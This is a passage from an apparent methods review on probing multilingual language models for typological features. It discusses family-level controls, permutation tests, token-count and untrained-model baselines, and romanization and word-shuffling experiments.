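These results concern embeddings that a network learned for each language as a whole, so they don't directly show how accessibility changes across a transformer's layers. Östling later added mBERT and XLM-R to some of the comparisons, but reported one score per model rather than one per layer.

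The full rule is hard to apply to a transformer because too few languages are available. Östling counts 132 families in the Bible corpus but only 16 among the languages of mT5, a multilingual transformer from Google. Thirteen of the 16 are in Eurasia, two in Africa and one in the region that includes New Guinea. If the test language is Eurasian, removing its region leaves about three families to learn from. Östling and Kurfalı did not evaluate a feature if the evaluation set represented fewer than 50 families.

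Probing a transformer on Bible text in hundreds of extra languages would not solve this problem, because the model would have been trained on little or no text in most of them. A low score might reflect that lack of training data rather than a lack of grammatical abstraction.

A workable compromise is to hold out whole families and drop the rule about regions, perhaps replacing it with a minimum distance between training and test languages. The table shows what a probe can still use under each kind of split when Hindi is the test language.

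| Split | Training data that can help with Hindi | What can still give the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | Other Hindi sentences | The identity of the language |
| One language held out | Marathi, Urdu, Bengali | Close relatives |
| Paired relatives | Marathi | The paired relative and its branch |
| One family held out | Tamil, Turkish | Neighbours that share features through contact |
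| Family, region and contact held out | Yoruba, Quechua | Correlated grammatical features |

Even the compromise leaves few data points. With one language from each of 16 families, eight with each word order, a probe must classify at least 12 languages correctly before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Random guessing would get 12 or more right 3.8% of the time, and 11 or more right 10.5% of the time. A rise in accuracy from 75% at one layer to 94% at another would be a difference of three languages. Redrawing the language that represents each family, as Östling and Kurfalı did, shows how much the score depends on that choice, but it does not increase the number of families.

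A probe can't learn ancestry labels when whole families are held out for testing. If every Indo-European language is in the test set, the label "Indo-European" is 0 throughout the training set. The genealogy curve that Verma and colleagues plotted is still useful as a measure of how easily a probe could exploit ancestry at each layer.

### Accuracy within a language and transfer between languages

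Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) show in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* that the two kinds of test can behave differently across layers. They probed four decoders for the difficulty of about 4,000 competition mathematics problems, with difficulty scores based on how often people had solved each problem. They translated the problems from English into 20 other languages, trained a ridge regression on one language at a time and tested it on new problems in the same language or another. The test problems were the same in every language, so a probe could not benefit from having seen a test problem in translation.

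In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes predicted difficulty in their own language best at layer 30 on average, with a rank correlation of 0.82. They transferred best to other languages at about layer 16, with a correlation of 0.78. At the layer that was best for the probe's own language, the correlation in other languages was 0.18 lower. Testing only within languages would have suggested that the model represents difficulty best near the output, where the representation was much less shared between languages.

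Transfer also peaked earlier than within-language accuracy in the other three models, though in Qwen3-8B both peaks came in the first half of the network. The late within-language peak is shallow. In Llama-3.1-8B, the within-language correlation at the layer best for transfer was only 0.014 below its peak, so accuracy within a language was almost level from the middle of the network onwards. The main change with depth was in how well probes transferred.

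Civelli and colleagues scored their probes by how well they ranked the problems by difficulty. If deeper layers only added a different constant vector to each language's activations, every prediction in a language would shift by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same. The loss of transfer therefore means that the relation between activations and difficulty differed from language to language. Civelli and colleagues did not test whether the models use either form of the information.

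A typological label is the same for every example in a language, whereas difficulty varies from problem to problem. A typological study therefore has no within-language accuracy to compare with transfer, and its probes read the constant shifts between languages that cannot affect a ranking of problems within one language. The closest equivalent is to fit the probes twice at every layer, once with relatives of the test language in the training set and once without, and to plot both curves for the same test languages. The two training sets should contain the same number of languages, since a probe trained on fewer examples will usually score lower. If the curve with relatives rises while the other stays flat or falls, the deeper layers have made families easier to recognise. If both rise, relatives do not explain the rise, although a correlated feature such as the use of suffixes still might.

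## Control tasks and baselines for labels that belong to whole languages

A probe trained on relatives of its test languages can score well by exploiting shared ancestry alone, and multilingual models cover too few language families for every study to hold out whole families. Researchers can instead measure how well a probe scores through such shortcuts. They can train it on the same activations with random labels (a control task), or on the real labels with simpler inputs, such as word counts, in place of the activations (a baseline). Both methods need adjusting for typology, because a typological label applies to a whole language and often to a whole family.

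### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang designed their control tasks for labels of single words. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely, and used it wherever the word occurred. If they drew the preposition tag for *run*, they labelled every *run* a preposition, whether it was a noun or a verb in its sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. On test words that never occurred in training, it can only guess.

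Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network with 1,000 hidden units. The network's extra 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a network of the same kind was more accurate with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%).

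Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. The tagging network's selectivity with dropout was 4.1 points. Choenni and Shutova also relied on dropout when probing for typology, and they compared their probe with untrained encoders, not with random labels.

Selectivity is hard to compare between studies because the number of labels and the length of training can both change how much a probe memorises. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, 2023), a small neural probe for parts of speech scored 96% on the real task and 63% on the control, a selectivity of 33 points. There were only 17 tags, and the probe trained for the same number of steps on the control as on the real task.

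### Accuracy that comes from recognising the word

Li and Subramani studied 25 models, including recent ones from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and also ran a control that gave each distinct word form a random class. For inflection, selectivity was between 40 and 60 points across models and languages. For the dictionary form, such as *walk* for *walked*, selectivity stayed near zero at every depth, even though linear probes were 80% to 100% accurate in the early layers of the models tested on English.

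This is probably because a word form almost completely determines its dictionary form, so both the real task and the control require memorising words one at a time. Many words share inflectional patterns, such as the ending *-ed*, so a probe can learn inflection without memorising every word. Li and Subramani add that there are far more dictionary forms than inflections and that rare words cause most of the errors, so the difference in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

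Accuracy for dictionary forms fell with depth while selectivity stayed near zero, so accuracy on the random labels fell about as much. The accuracy curve therefore mostly reflects how easily a probe can recognise words at each layer. A rising typological curve could similarly reflect how easily a probe can recognise languages or families.

### Twelve languages in four families

Suppose a study has 12 languages in four families of three. Two of the families are entirely OV, and the other two are entirely VO. Researchers train a probe on two languages from each family and test it on the third. Suppose also that the layer places related languages close together and holds no other information about grammar. The probe labels all four test languages correctly, because each lies next to two related training languages with the same label.

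To build a control, the researchers might toss a coin to assign each language a label. A test language's label is then unrelated to those of its relatives, so the probe is right about half the time on the control task. Selectivity is about 50 points, which looks like strong evidence that the layer represents word order.

They could instead pick two of the four families at random and label all their languages OV. Each test language then has the same random label as its relatives, so the probe again scores 100% and selectivity is 0. This is the fair comparison because the real labels are also constant within families. The probe relied on that regularity, and tossing a coin for each language removes it.

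A linear probe on a whole layer can learn any assignment of OV and VO labels to four language families. In three dimensions, a flat surface can separate any two of four points from the other two, unless all four lie in one plane, and mBERT's layers have 768 dimensions. A probe on a single neuron is more limited, since it can separate the families only if the two OV families have the two highest or the two lowest average activations. But a neuron that orders the four families at random has a one in three chance of meeting this condition. With thousands of neurons, many would separate OV from VO families without responding to word order.

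A layer with an abstract representation of word order would still show zero selectivity on these 12 languages, because the probe would score 100% on both the real labels and the random family labels. Testing these languages therefore cannot show whether a layer has such a representation, whatever the model does.

Languages in the same family rarely all share a label. Suppose each language has its family's usual label with probability 0.9. A probe that copies the label of one relative is right with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so 82% accuracy is not evidence that the probe detects anything beyond ancestry. The control labels should vary within families at the same rate, so researchers can draw a random label for each family and then switch each language's label with probability 0.1.

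### Finding the right group to randomise

The right level for the random labels depends on what the test data share with the training data.

| Split | What the probe can recognise | Unit that gets a random label |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences of one language in both sets | The language | Language |
| Relatives in both sets | The family or branch | Family or branch |
| Whole families held out, neighbours in both sets | The region | Region |

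Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, faced the same problem with a different kind of group. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They took the hidden state at each token of these steps and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer at once. They then trained linear probes to predict from the state whether the second run gave the right answer. States from early in the chain led to right answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain.

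They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, so chance is 0.5. Over 25 tasks, the average was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. They then built two controls:

- The origin control gives every state at the same position one random label, with the overall success rate preserved. Control probes scored 0.62 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen.
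- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so every position keeps its success rate. Control probes scored 0.55 and 0.53.

Probes on the real labels beat the within-position control in all 50 combinations of task and model. Against the origin control, Qwen's probe for the task of judging causes had a selectivity of −0.02. Mehrafarin and Konstas also kept all the states from each chain in the same fold, since those states are strongly correlated.

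In typology, language families replace positions in both controls. The origin control assigns a random label to each family, as in the example of the 12 languages. The within-position control becomes a shuffle of the real labels within each family, which preserves the family's share of OV languages. If all the languages in a family have the same label, the shuffle changes nothing, so selectivity there is zero by construction. The shuffle is informative only where related languages differ, as French and Italian do on postverbal negation, so it shows how much of the sample can be used to distinguish grammar from ancestry.

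Some published controls randomise at too low a level. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of 3,527 cities from a model's representation of their names. As a control, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, ten times, and reported the error reduction:

1 − (error on the real task) / (average error on the control tasks)

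For regression, a score that compares the probe's error with its error on shuffled labels serves the same purpose as selectivity. A score of 0 means the probe did no better than with shuffled labels, and 1 means it made no errors. All the models scored well above 0 at predicting the locations of cities. But the cities were split randomly into training and test sets, so most test cities probably had others from the same country in the training set. The average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, and the predictions were roughly right about the continent, as one might expect if the probes mainly recognised the country or region. A shuffle that moved each country's cities together would have been a harder baseline to beat.

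### Permutation tests and the number of families

Repeating a control with many random assignments gives a permutation test. If b of m random assignments score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Researchers usually call the result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

With four families, there are six ways to label two as OV and two as VO. A linear probe scores the same when OV and VO are swapped, so only three of these assignments are distinct, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/3. This permutation test therefore cannot reach significance on these 12 languages, however clearly the layer represents word order.

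A test that shuffles labels among the 12 languages conceals this problem. Of the 924 ways to choose six OV languages out of 12, only six give all languages in each family the same label. A probe that recognises only families would therefore score higher on the true labels than on nearly all the shuffled ones, and its result would look highly significant.

Significance at the 0.05 level requires at least seven families. With three OV and four VO families, there are 35 distinct label assignments, so the smallest possible p is 0.029. Six families give at most 15 distinct assignments (two against four), so the smallest possible p is 0.067.

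The eleven languages that Verma and colleagues list for their romanization experiment are just enough for a significant result if each branch of Indo-European counts as a separate group. That gives seven groups: Indic, Japanese and Korean are OV, and Slavic, English, Spanish and Chinese are VO. A unit that perfectly separated the OV groups from the VO groups would reach p = 0.029 if the label and the unit were chosen in advance. This would not be significant after correcting for a search over dozens of labels and thousands of neurons. If Indo-European counts as one family, the sample has four families, and one of them contains both word orders.

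Mehrafarin and Konstas also used a grouped permutation test. Their probes transferred better between tasks of the same reasoning type, such as two arithmetic tasks, than between tasks of different types (0.71 against 0.65 for Llama). Because many of the 600 task pairs they compared share a task and so are not independent, they shuffled the types among the 25 tasks instead. None of 100,000 shuffles produced as large a difference. The test could be strong because there were 25 tasks to shuffle, and four language families would be too few.

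The same procedure can test whether typological probe scores rise with depth. For each random assignment, researchers rerun the probe at every layer and subtract the average score in the early layers from the average in the late layers. They then compare the difference for the real labels with the differences for the random ones. This accounts for any tendency of scores to rise with depth regardless of the labels.

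### Activations can help with random labels

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, because random labels have no connection to the representation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption with GPT-2, an English decoder. They compared a linear probe and a small neural network with a method that trains a prefix to the input instead of an external classifier and has the model itself output the label. The table shows accuracy on real and random part-of-speech tags, for the trained model and for a copy with random weights.

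| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Neural network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity (19.8 points, against 40.8 for the linear probe), which suggests that it memorises the most. But on the model with random weights, it scores barely better than always choosing the most common tag (12.58%), so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. All three methods do much worse on the random tags when the weights are random. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a control task does not measure the probe's ability alone, because it also depends on the activations.

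The objection is correct, but it matters less for comparisons between layers. If the probe, the languages and the training procedure are the same at every layer, differences in control accuracy must come from the activations. In typology, a control with random family labels then measures how easily a probe can recognise families at each layer. Hewitt and Liang used controls to compare ELMo's two layers.

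Researchers should therefore plot the real and control scores separately as well as their difference. Suppose accuracy on real labels is 75% at layer 4 and 95% at layer 20, while accuracy on random family labels rises from 60% to 90%. Selectivity falls from 15 points to 5. The rise in the control score shows that families have become easier to recognise, which explains much of the rise in real accuracy. The drop in selectivity need not mean that the layer has lost information about grammar, because the real score is near its ceiling and has little room to rise further.

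### Untrained models

An untrained model has the same architecture and tokenizer as the trained one, but random weights. If a probe does equally well on both, its score does not depend on anything the model learned.

When Choenni and Shutova gave their encoders random weights, the probe chose the most common label for every feature. This is surprising because random weights still give different vectors to different tokens, so the vectors for Hindi and Marathi, which share the Devanagari script, should be some distance from those for languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script. Li and colleagues found that a linear probe on a random GPT-2 tagged parts of speech with 39% accuracy, three times the majority baseline. Choenni and Shutova used the same training settings for every task, and these may not have suited the activations of a random network. If so, their baseline is too low. Researchers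 should tune the probe separately for the untrained model and average over several sets of random weights.

Researchers who use an untrained model as a baseline also have to choose which weights to randomise. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and passed them through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe on the result tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, close to the 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. But the trained layer's selectivity was 31.4 points, against 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that probes on the trained layer relied less on recognising words. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this difference and suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

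A layer curve needs a baseline from probing every layer of the untrained model. If scores rise with depth there too, something other than learning causes the rise, such as growth in the size of activations.

### The embedding layer and word counts

The token vectors in the embedding layer (layer 0) have not passed through attention, so their average over a language's text does not depend on the order of the words. A probe that predicts object–verb order from this average must be using which tokens occur and how often.

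Choenni and Shutova included layer 0, the embedding layer. If their flat curves for mBERT and XLM-R extend to that layer for the order of object and verb, the probes could identify the OV languages almost perfectly before the model had processed any word order. Verma and colleagues did not examine the embedding layer, so it is unclear how much, if at all, their probes improve on it in later layers.

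A still simpler baseline uses no model. Researchers count how often each token occurs in a language's text and train the probe on these frequencies. This is closely related to the embedding layer, because the average token vector is

average vector = Σₜ fₜ eₜ

where fₜ is the share of the text made up of token t and eₜ is that token's vector. It is a linear function of the frequencies, so a linear probe on the average vector can't express any rule that a linear probe on the frequencies could not. With few languages, the average vector may still do better, because it has far fewer dimensions and similar tokens have similar vectors.

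Probes can struggle to outperform classifiers that use only word counts. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, trained probes on each layer of Glot500-m, a multilingual encoder, to tell yes-or-no questions from questions with words like *who*. They compared these probes with classifiers that received only token counts, weighted to favor tokens that are rare in other sentences. The table gives the accuracy for each language, with the probe's score taken from its best layer.

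| Language | Better of two classifiers on token counts | Best layer of Glot500-m |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 97.4 | 85.7 |
| English | 83.6 | 97.3 |
| Finnish | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| Indonesian | 67.3 | 80.9 |
| Japanese | 64.1 | 82.6 |
| Korean | 73.6 | 76.4 |
| Russian | 86.4 | 97.3 |

Arabic marks yes-or-no questions with a particle, so counting tokens is enough to identify them, and this method beat the best of the model's 12 layers. The model did much better than token counting in Japanese and English, but only slightly better in Korean. Kokot and Poelman also ran controls with shuffled labels. Shuffling labels among sentences is appropriate here because question type varies within a language.

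Static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every context, can do as well as a transformer. Liétard and colleagues found that a neural probe on Word2Vec reduced the error on city coordinates by 0.67, compared with 0.42 to 0.59 for five transformers. If they had compared the transformers only with shuffled coordinates, the results would have looked like knowledge that only transformers acquire.

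### Family and location

The last baseline uses no text. The probe is trained on the real typological labels, but its inputs are each language's family, branch, latitude and longitude from lang2vec. Related or neighbouring languages often share labels, so this baseline can score well above always predicting the most common value. It gives one score for the whole study, shown as a horizontal line on the plot. Where the layer curve is below or close to that line, ancestry and geography are enough to explain the scores.

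The baseline, like the layer probe, depends on how the languages are split. When whole families are held out, the family columns are useless for the test languages, and only location can help predict their labels.

| Baseline | What the probe receives | What an equally good score means |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | Nothing | The probe has learned nothing about the feature |
| Family and location | Ancestry and coordinates | Relatives or neighbours are enough |
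| Token counts | Frequencies of tokens in the text | Vocabulary and script are enough |
| Embedding layer | Average of token vectors | The layers above added nothing that the probe can read |
| Untrained model | Activations from random weights | Training made no difference |

### What a layer adds

A layer can match a baseline and still hold something that the baseline lacks. *Conditional probing* distinguishes two comparisons for this reason. Let B be the baseline, φᵢ(X) the activations at layer i, Y the label and V the family of permitted probes. As before, H_V(Y | ·) is the smallest average log loss that a probe in V can reach with the given input. Ordinary baselined probing subtracts one score from the other:

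H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | φᵢ(X))

Conditional probing gives the probe the baseline and the layer together:

I_V(φᵢ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φᵢ(X))

Researchers train one probe on the baseline concatenated with the layer, and a second on the baseline concatenated with a vector of zeros, so that both probes are the same size. The difference in their performance estimates how much the layer adds beyond the baseline.

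Suppose a probe that predicts word order from family and location alone has a log loss of 0.5 bits per language, and a probe on layer 12 alone has the same loss. Baselined probing then gives zero. If a probe that uses both has a loss of only 0.2 bits, conditional probing gives 0.3 bits. The layer lacks some information about family or location but contains other information that helps predict word order. For a linear regression, the corresponding measure is the increase in R² when the layer is added to the baseline, multiplied by the variance of the label.

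For the 12 languages in four uniform families, the conditional score is zero at every layer, because the family already determines the label. The method needs either families whose languages differ in the label, or test families that are new to the probe and a baseline that still works for them, such as location or token counts. With so few languages, a probe trained on four baseline columns and 768 activations under a single penalty may ignore the baseline columns, so researchers should tune a separate penalty for each set of inputs.

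### How many labels the probe needs

Description-length probing, which Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed in 2020, measures both how quickly a probe learns and how well it performs in the end. It treats probing as sending the labels to a receiver who already has the activations. The message can be short if the activations make the labels easy to predict.

In the online version, the sender divides the data into blocks and transmits the first block's labels without any help from a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on this block and use its predictions to encode the second block, and so on, retraining each time. With K classes, n₁ labels in the first block and later blocks B₂, B₃ and so on, the length in bits is

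L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | xⱼ)

where i runs over the later blocks, j over the languages in block Bᵢ, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct label. Without a probe, n labels cost n log₂ K bits.

Suppose 16 unrelated languages, eight of them OV, are split into blocks of four, four and eight. Without a probe, encoding their word-order labels takes 16 bits. If the probe at layer 20 gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 from the second block on, the labels take 4 + 12 × 0.15, or about 5.8 bits. If the probe at layer 4 guesses at random in the second block and reaches 0.9 only in the third, they take 4 + 4 + 8 × 0.15, or about 9.2 bits. A probe trained on eight or more languages does equally well at both layers, but at layer 20 four are enough.

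This method suits typology, where labels are scarce, but it is as sensitive to ancestry as accuracy is. If the 12 languages in four families arrive in blocks of one language per family, encoding the first block takes 4 bits and the other eight labels take almost none, because the probe has already been trained on a relative of each language. The total is about a third of the 12 bits needed without a probe, and it would be the same if each family's label were assigned at random. Researchers should therefore put each family in a single block, average over many random orders of the families, and compare the result with a family-level control.

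### Controls in the 2026 study, and a minimum for others

When Verma and colleagues ablated a set of neurons, they also ablated an equally large set drawn at random from the model as a control. For their typological probes, they describe no control with random labels. Their plots comparing groups of neurons include a "baseline", but it consists of other neurons tested on the real labels. The main text defines it as all the neurons selected under either of two conditions, such as original and romanized text, while the appendix defines it as all the neurons in a layer. Either baseline can show that some neurons score higher than others, but not how high neurons would score on labels unrelated to grammar.

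The missing control would take little compute, since it needs no new activations. Researchers would replace the typological labels with random labels that are constant within families, and repeat the whole analysis, including the ridge penalty, the folds and the choice of the best label in each group. The random labels should also be as correlated with each other as the real ones. Giving each family the complete set of labels of another family is an easy way to do this, since it keeps SVO order and subject-before-verb order together. If the random curve rises as steeply as the real one, the rise in the real curve does not show that grammar becomes more accessible with depth.

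At a minimum, a study that reports a typological score at each layer should also report the following:

1. The score on random labels at the same layer, from the same probe and the same selection steps. The labels should be constant within whatever group the training and test languages share, usually the family, and the plot should show the spread over many random assignments.
2. The score at the same layer of an untrained copy of the model, with the probe tuned separately.
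3. The scores from token counts, and from family and location, as horizontal lines.
4. The number of families with each value of the feature, and the smallest p-value that this number allows.

If a study probes the residual stream or hidden states, the embedding layer is already the first point on the curve. Researchers have to add it if they probe feed-forward neurons, as Verma and colleagues report doing in their main text. Conditional probing is necessary when a layer's score is close to the score from language family and location, because the layer may still add information that comparing the two scores doesn't show.

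## Separating grammar from script and vocabulary

A probe for word order can beat its control tasks without responding to word order, because languages with similar grammar often share a script or many of their words. Verma and colleagues used two changes to the text that can test for this. They romanized text, which rewrites it in Latin letters but keeps the words, and they shuffled text, which destroys the word order but keeps the words and the script.

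### Why script and words give away typology

Related and neighbouring languages tend to share scripts as well as grammar and words, because scripts spread through religion, trade and government. In the eleven languages of the romanization experiment, script predicts the order of object and verb. English and Spanish (Latin letters), Russian and Bulgarian (Cyrillic) and Chinese are VO. Hindi and Marathi (Devanagari), Bengali, Urdu, Korean and Japanese are OV. The only overlap is in Chinese characters, which Japanese mixes with its own syllable signs. A probe could get Marathi right just by recognising Devanagari, as in Choenni and Shutova's experiment.

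Shared words work in the same way. Östling and Kurfalı note that a classifier might predict Dutch adjective order correctly only because Dutch words resemble German ones. Putting every language in one script does not remove this cue. Before training their character-level language model, they converted the Bible translations into Latin letters and merged some spellings to approximate pronunciation. Even so, the model's embeddings predicted word order only when the classifier's training set included relatives of the test language.

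A common script can strengthen the cue, since related words then share more letters. *Universal or Language-Family-Specific Script Unification for Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) compared ways to write 11 Turkic languages in one script and found that the differences in results mainly tracked how many short letter sequences the languages shared.

A probe also does not need different scripts to tell languages apart. Four of the five languages that Kim and Lee's probes easily identified use Latin letters.

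Script can also make scores rise with depth. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji et al., 2026) trained linear probes to distinguish Hindi and Arabic sentences in their usual scripts from romanized versions of the same sentences. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from near chance in early layers to near perfect in later ones. A word-order probe that relied on script could improve with depth in the same way. The near-chance accuracy in early layers is surprising, because the two versions share hardly any tokens and even their average token vectors should differ. The early differences may have been too small in scale for the probe to detect, which is also a risk with a fixed ridge penalty.

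### Units that respond to particular languages

In both experiments, Verma and colleagues checked whether changing the text changes which units respond selectively to a language. They find these language-associated units by their low entropy, a measure from *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). For each unit, let pₖ be the share of tokens in language k on which its activation is above zero. Dividing by the sum over all languages gives

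qₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

and the entropy of these values is

H = −Σₖ qₖ log₂ qₖ

Suppose the only two languages are Hindi and English, and a neuron is active on 40% of Hindi tokens and 10% of English tokens. The rescaled values are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.72 bits. A neuron active on 25% of tokens in each language has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two languages, and one active only in Hindi has an entropy of 0.

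A neuron active on 4% of Hindi tokens and 1% of English tokens also has an entropy of 0.72, because rescaling discards how active the neuron is overall. Verma and colleagues therefore set a threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities and drop neurons that never exceed it in any language. From the rest, they keep the 1% with the lowest entropy and assign each neuron to every language in which it exceeds the threshold. If the threshold were 30%, the first neuron would count as a Hindi neuron, and the one active on 4% and 1% of tokens would be dropped. An SAE feature belongs to every language in which its activation probability is at least 80% of its highest probability in any language.

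*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that neurons shared by several languages still count as specific to those languages if their entropy is low.

### Native and romanized text

Verma and colleagues romanized sentences from FLORES+ with the ICU Transliterator, making one version with diacritics, such as the *ā* in *kitāb* ("book"), and one without. They selected units separately for each version and compared the sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For sets of equal size, a similarity of 0.3 means they share 46% of their units, and 0.7 means they share 82%.

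In Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity between native and romanized text was mostly below 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. Native and romanized Hindi had largely separate sets of units. In every language, the units for romanized text also had near-zero overlap with the English units. Across layers, the overlap between native and romanized neurons rose modestly to about 0.3 near layer 9 and then fell, while the overlap between SAE features stayed low. In Gemma-2-2B, both overlaps rose somewhat in the middle layers. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models keep parallel, script-specific representations of the same language.

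Their own data suggest that a difference smaller than a change of script matters. The two romanized versions both use Latin letters, yet their sets of units overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the native-script set. Removing diacritics changes the tokens but not the script or the words, so the units may respond more to particular tokens than to scripts.

The near-zero overlap with English is partly a result of the method. Selecting for low entropy removes units that respond to many languages, which are the units most likely to respond to both English and romanized Hindi.

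The selection can also exaggerate the separation between native and romanized text. With a threshold of 30%, a neuron active on 31% of native Hindi tokens and 29% of romanized ones would leave the Hindi set, even though its behaviour had hardly changed. A neuron's rank also depends on the other languages, which were romanized too. A neuron that responds to the syllable *ka* might be selective in the native run but active in most languages in the romanized run.

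English and Spanish can serve as a check on this. Their text changes little or not at all, so any overlap they lose must come mostly from the selection. As expected, Verma and colleagues report higher overlap for Spanish than for the other languages. Another check is to vary the cut-off, as *Language Arithmetics* (2025) does, using the lowest 1% to 5% of neurons by entropy.

### Do larger models understand romanized text?

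Low overlap could mean that a small model cannot interpret romanized Hindi. To rule this out, Verma and colleagues tested larger models on translation into English, with eight example translations in each prompt. They scored the results with BERTScore, which compares the vectors of the words in a translation with those in a reference translation. A perfect match scores 1.

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, romanized | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
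|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Russian | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Bengali | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Marathi | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Korean | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
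| Japanese | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The larger models do much better on romanized text, but only Russian and Bulgarian come close to their native-script scores. Spanish doesn't test the effect of romanization because it is already written in Latin letters. Japanese and Korean stay at or below 0.20 even in Gemma-2-9B, and Urdu scores 0.19 in Llama-3-8B. Some of the romanized text may have been close to unreadable. Urdu spelling usually omits short vowels, so a letter-by-letter conversion omits them too. ICU's general conversion to Latin letters gives Chinese characters their Mandarin readings, even in Japanese text.

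Verma and colleagues conclude that the models understand romanized text but process it in separate subspaces. The scores support the claim of understanding for two closely related Slavic languages and, more weakly, for Hindi. For most of the other languages, poor understanding remains a plausible cause of the low overlap.

The overlap between native and romanized units also grew with model size, from a similarity of about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. For sets of equal size, this is a rise from about 20% shared units to 40%. The separation persists in the larger model, as Verma and colleagues say, but it is considerably weaker.

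### Shuffled words

In the second experiment, Verma and colleagues randomly reordered the words within each sentence of FLORES+ and two other multilingual datasets, then selected the units again. In Llama-3.2-1B, many languages kept most of their units. Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the Cyrillic languages often had similarities above 0.7. Several Latin-script languages had lower overlap, though only among SAE features. The distributions of entropy and activation probability barely changed. In Llama-3-8B, the overlap under shuffling was about 0.60, more than twice the overlap under romanization.

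The figures for Chinese, Japanese and Thai need a caveat because these languages do not put spaces between words. A program that finds words by looking for spaces would barely split their sentences, and Verma and colleagues do not describe a separate step for finding word boundaries. Korean and Russian do use spaces, so missing spaces cannot explain their high overlap.

The result also covers only the units that the entropy measure selects. A neuron that tracks whether a verb has already appeared could be active in every language, in which case it would have high entropy and not be in any of the sets. The experiment does not cover the word-order attention heads described in *Separating Syntax from Language*. The shuffling shows that the units most selective for a language respond mainly to its tokens.

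### Typology in the units that survive

For romanization, Verma and colleagues then compared typological probe scores between units selected only for native text, only for romanized text, or for both. Units selected for both had the highest average R² for genealogy, syntax and phonology. This held for neurons and SAE features in both small models, although the differences between groups were smaller for Gemma's neurons. Verma and colleagues infer that typological abstraction is concentrated in units robust to a change of script.

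This may have a less interesting explanation. The sets pool all languages, and English and Spanish units are the most likely to survive because English and Spanish text hardly changes. Many of the surviving units may therefore respond to western European languages. Such units could predict several labels, including Indo-European ancestry and VO order, without being abstract. Leaving English and Spanish out of the pooled sets would test this.

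Verma and colleagues took the activations for the probes from FLORES+, apparently in the native scripts. Units selected only for romanized text may be nearly inactive on native text, and a fixed ridge penalty lowers the scores of units with small activations. This could also explain the low scores of the romanized-only units, but not those of the units selected only for native text.

In the shuffling test, however, neurons selected only for ordinary text, only for text with shuffled word order, or for both had similar typological scores. SAE features selected for only one version scored higher than those selected for both. Units selected only for shuffled text therefore predict syntactic labels about as well as units selected only for ordinary text.

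This is a reason to doubt that a syntax curve measures word order. A probe that predicts OV order from such units may be responding to Hindi's postpositions, to common endings or to the script, all of which remain after shuffling. Some of Östling and Kurfalı's word-order classifiers likewise turned out to detect affixes. However, the experiment doesn't settle the question, since "syntax" covers more than word order and the group scores are averages over the best label for each unit.

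### Running the probe on changed text

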